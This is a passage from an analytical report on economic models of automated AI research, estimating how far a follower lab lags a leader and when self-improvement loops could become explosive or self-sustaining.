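Here g_R is the growth rate of research effort, with continuous compounding. Ho and Whitfill's data for OpenAI give rates of 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff (the 3.7-fold and 2.3-fold annual growth mentioned earlier). With weights of 0.67 on compute and 0.33 on staff, g_R is 1.15. A follower with a tenth of both inputs is 2.30/1.15 = 2.0 years behind. If its staff is always as large as the leader's, the lag is 0.67 × 2.30/1.15 = 1.3 years. The second figure holds only if σ is 1, because otherwise the weights would shift as compute outgrew staff.

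These lags, which Ho and Whitfill did not calculate, come from applying one company's growth rates to two companies and assuming that the follower copies nothing. They cover only algorithms. The follower with equal staff also trains its models with a tenth of the compute, so its finished models would be about 1.6 years behind.

The lag takes years to build up. In the next table, two companies start with the same algorithms, perhaps because the follower has just stolen the leader's, and from then on the follower puts in a tenth of the leader's effort. The table assumes φ is 0.5, which makes λ about 0.48.

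| Years after the start | Follower's algorithmic efficiency relative to the leader's | Follower's rate of improvement relative to the leader's | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 33% | 0 |
| 1 | 52% | 47% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 31% | 60% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 14% | 89% | 1.8 |
| Long run | 11% | 100% | 2.0 |

A theft of algorithms would therefore help the follower for several years, but most of the benefit would be gone after two.

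Real followers have reproduced individual breakthroughs within months, as with AlphaFold 2 and o1, so they must be drawing on more than their own research. Suppose a follower makes a tenth of the leader's effort but its algorithms stay only seven months behind overall. With the same values of φ and λ, its own research would supply 46% of the improvement it needs to keep pace, and copying would have to supply the other 54%. If leaders became better at keeping secrets, the lag could triple without any change in chips or staff.

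### When better algorithms supply more researchers

The estimates of these lags assume that research effort grows only as companies hire people and buy chips. Once AI systems do the research, better algorithms also let the same chips run more AI researchers, which then improve the algorithms further. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that similar loops already exist, such as better computer chips powering better tools for designing chips. In the past, the loop was too weak to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

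Whitfill and Wu work out when it would be strong enough. They hold chips and human staff constant, put the formula for automated labour into the CES function, and put the result into Jones's law. They call growth explosive if efficiency would reach infinity in a finite time, which requires the total power of A on the right-hand side of the law to be above 1. The last column of the table is a separate calculation for two rivals. It assumes that the follower has a tenth of the leader's chips, neither company gets any more, and AI systems do all the research. It shows the eventual efficiency of the leader's algorithms as a multiple of the follower's, using the ratio of 0.95 and an α of two-thirds.

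| σ | Condition for explosive growth | Long-run gap in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 9-fold |
| 1 | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 | 25-fold |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | No practical limit |

When σ is below 1, experiments limit research effort, so adding researchers eventually stops helping. Growth could then be explosive only if φ were above 1, which would mean ideas got easier to find as the field advanced. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers would then be enough to set off an explosion. Strong complementarity between researchers and experiments therefore limits how far the leader can pull away from a rival. Automation gives the leader a burst of progress, after which its advantage is again limited to what its extra experiments provide.

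When σ is 1, the loop is weaker because only the labour part of research effort grows with A. With α at two-thirds, λ/(1−φ) would have to be above 3 for explosive growth, and the estimate for OpenAI is 0.95. The leader's growth is therefore not explosive, but its advantage in chips matters more because better algorithms also give it more researchers.

When σ is above 1, researchers can do without more experiments, and the loop works at full strength. The ratio then only has to be above 1 for growth to be explosive. Whitfill and Wu consider this possible but say that the evidence from other fields is mixed. At a ratio of 0.95, growth would not be explosive. The formula would still let a tenfold advantage in chips grow into a gap of 10^19, but both companies would reach the physical limits of software long before the gap became that large.

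An example above the threshold shows how fast a lead could grow. Let φ be 0.5 and λ be 1, and let the leader's algorithms start out improving at a rate that, if constant, would make them seven times as efficient in a year. In the formula, their efficiency becomes infinite after one year. A follower that started with the same algorithms and a tenth of the chips would take ten years to reach that point, and after one year its algorithms would be only 23% more efficient than at the start. A rival with as many chips as the leader but two months behind would also see the efficiency gap grow, although the lag would stay at two months. The leader's algorithms would be 1.4 times as efficient as the rival's at the start, 1.8 times after six months and nine times after eleven months.

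The same lag in years can thus mean different gaps in efficiency. If both companies' number of chips kept growing 3.7-fold a year, and growth were not explosive, an automated follower with a tenth of the chips would eventually be about 1.8 years behind at any value of σ, because the leader had as many chips 1.8 years earlier. σ would determine how much the leader's algorithms improved in that time. They would be nine times as efficient as the follower's with weak feedback, and 25 times as efficient with a σ of 1.

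#### The time each round takes

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes a prediction of infinite growth by a finite date as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before then. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. If dA/dt equals A·log(A), for example, the logarithm of A grows exponentially, but A is finite at every date. The power laws that economists favour exclude this possibility, so they may make a runaway look more likely than it is.

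Ord thinks they neglect the generation time, the time it takes for one AI system to help build the next. However large each improvement is, growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time falls towards zero. Training runs and experiments take time even at a company with plenty of chips. He still expects self-improvement to widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. A follower six months behind is one generation behind if a generation takes six months, but six generations behind if it takes one month.

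*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) builds this delay into a model of the loop. Its reproduction number, by analogy with epidemics, is the boost that a small gain in AI capability gives to later research, after losses in testing and deployment, divided by the rate at which progress makes further progress harder. When this number is above 1, small gains grow from one generation to the next. In the simplest version of the model, more compute speeds up research without changing the number, so a follower with few chips can also have a self-amplifying loop, though a slower one.

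The delay also limits how much the leader gains from its chips. Suppose both companies have a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of half a year, and the product of research speed and growing difficulty is 10 a year at the leader and 1 a year at the follower. Burtsev's equation then implies that a small gain doubles in about 1.0 years at the leader and 2.4 years at the follower. A tenfold advantage in research speed makes the loop run only 2.3 times as fast, and without a shorter delay, no number of chips could bring the doubling time below 0.85 years. Burtsev has no empirical estimates of these quantities, so the example shows only that the leader's advantage could be much smaller than tenfold if waiting is the main constraint.

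### Whether a fixed elasticity is the wrong tool

The online post that quotes Peter Pedroni's criticism of the CES function objects that the function covers only a single period. Whether progress explodes depends on what happens over many periods, as the company's discoveries make the same chips more productive. Even if Epoch AI is right that extra researchers would add little in any one period, progress could still explode over many.

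This is a good reason not to infer the long-run outcome directly from σ. It is a weaker objection to Whitfill and Wu, who use their CES function only to calculate the research effort that goes into Jones's law, which then models how ideas accumulate. The post itself accepts that the two can be combined this way.

A reader of Whitfill and Wu's forum draft raised a more serious problem. Better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments at a given capability, as well as more researchers. Research effort is then proportional to A, as shown earlier, and with F for the CES function, Jones's law becomes

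dA/dt = θ · A^(φ+λ) · [F(E, K/c)]^λ

The condition for explosive growth is now φ + λ > 1 at every value of σ. Complementarity still slows research, because F is smaller, but it no longer stops the loop. The leader's advantage is also no longer limited to ninefold, since the first row of the table would become the same as the last. A follower could then face a leader with explosive growth even if researchers were useless without experiments.

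The algebra is right, and Whitfill and Wu accepted it for raw compute, but whether it describes real research depends on two assumptions. The first is that software for experiments improves as fast as software for running researchers. Another participant doubted this, because experiments mostly consist of training models, while automated researchers need inference. The participants therefore split A into efficiency at experiments and efficiency at running researchers. If σ is below 1, the slower of the two limits growth, and growth is explosive only if returns to research are high enough for both (leaving aside the unlikely case in which φ is above 1). Complementarity then matters again if the two differ.

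The second assumption is that the experiments don't have to get bigger. Whitfill and Wu note that if only near-frontier experiments are useful, better algorithms don't let a company run more of them. On the forum, they suggested a way around this, and the reader agreed. A company could stop raising the capability of its models for a while and train equally good ones with less and less compute. Its experiments would then need less compute too, and it could later use the resulting workforce for a jump in capability.

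This works in theory, but it would be an odd strategy for a leader under pressure, which would have to stop releasing better models while rivals caught up. It suits a follower better, because the leader has already passed the follower's level of capability. So the objection shows that a σ below 1 doesn't rule out an explosion, but not that an explosion is likely. The returns to research still have to be high enough, and 0.95 is slightly too low.

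A formula with fixed parameters also has difficulty accounting for changes in what AI systems can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that the usual model treats intelligence as a matter of numbers, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper instead divides research into tasks. In its model, greater capability increases the share of tasks that AI systems can do, while greater efficiency increases the amount of work they do on those tasks, much as population growth would.

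This distinction matters for a follower because one of the two is easier to copy. Training on a leader's outputs may teach the follower's systems to do a new kind of task, but how much work they do still depends on the follower's chips. If the follower had too few staff to keep up with that task, automating it would also help in a way that σ doesn't capture.

Standard growth models also assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because people or AI systems can only work at the same time if the research divides into useful tasks whose results can be recombined. It still considers a technological explosion probable once machines do the research. The leader has ten times as many researchers to keep busy, so such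 a limit would affect it first and should narrow the gap.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask for less than an explosion. They look for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in human staff or chips. It requires that

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from capability) × (gain in capability from efficiency) > 1

The return to research is again the ratio λ/(1−φ). They set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last factor comes from comparing models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If better algorithms work like extra training compute, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by 1%, which is about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than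 Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the first version of its coding agent. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at that time. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's staff report that Claude now makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% a point. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same period, so they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

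Several parts of this calculation could move the answer across the threshold:

- The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it measures people's work rather than research effort. The 1.6-fold gain in research effort calculated earlier for a σ of 1 comes to only 3% a point.
- The average hides any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would be about 19% a point, above the threshold.
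- Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year. With research effort still tripling, the first would raise the threshold to about 42% and the second would lower it to 7%, less than the 9% estimate.

Only the 9% and 15% figures come from Cunningham and colleagues, who also stress the uncertainty. Two of them, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

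Their paper also gives a second way to estimate the missing number, which connects it to experiments. Suppose a model one point better is worth a certain percentage more copies of the old model. Older estimates imply 15–30%. The gain in research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. Even at 30%, this share would have to be at least half for the gain to reach the threshold of 15% a point. If experiments take two-thirds of the budget, the share is at most a third and the gain at most 10%, so the loop would stay below the threshold even if the company employed no people.

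This share would also change. If researchers and experiments are complements, the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers falls as they become abundant, and the loop weakens just as automation advances. If the two are substitutes, the share rises and the loop gets stronger. Because the condition depends on percentages and not on the number of chips, a follower that divides its budget like the leader would cross the threshold at about the same capability, but later.

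An acceleration may also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt" in which AI speeds up only some kinds of algorithm. For example, if a system's total compute is the sum of what two processes need, and AI reduces the compute needed for only one, the other soon accounts for almost all of the total. If the leader's spurt ended this way, the follower would have time to repeat the same improvements and close much of the gap.

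### More money and shared discoveries

The two-year lag assumes that the follower always has a tenth of the leader's chips. Self-improvement could change that ratio, because a company with better models earns more and can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that such effects are already under way at individual AI companies, and warn that even small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power between companies or countries. If the leader's chips grew 3.7-fold a year and the follower's threefold, a tenfold gap would become nearly 19-fold in three years.

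*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop, in which greater output funds more research, with a technological one, in which research in each field makes research in other fields more productive. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, automating all software research but only 5% of research in other fields leads to infinite output within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough.

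That conclusion is compatible with a low σ because the model allows the number of chips to grow. A shortage of experiments lasts only until the economy builds more chips or AI systems learn to do the tasks that hold research back. But the model represents fields of research, not competing companies, so it doesn't determine who gets the new chips. If the leader buys most of them, faster economic growth leaves the follower further behind.

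Shared discoveries have the opposite effect. In Burtsev's model, a group of companies can have a self-amplifying loop even if none of them has one alone. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.8, and each passes on enough discoveries to add 0.3 to the other's, the number for the pair is 1.1. Burtsev compares three closed companies, the strongest of which is at the threshold, with three open ones that are all below it and put in 20% less effort. The gaps between the closed companies widen. The open companies reach the higher of his two levels of capability after 12.6 years, while the first closed company takes 16.5. Burtsev chose the numbers as illustrations, not forecasts, but the comparison shows that copying can speed up the leader as well as the follower if discoveries flow both ways.
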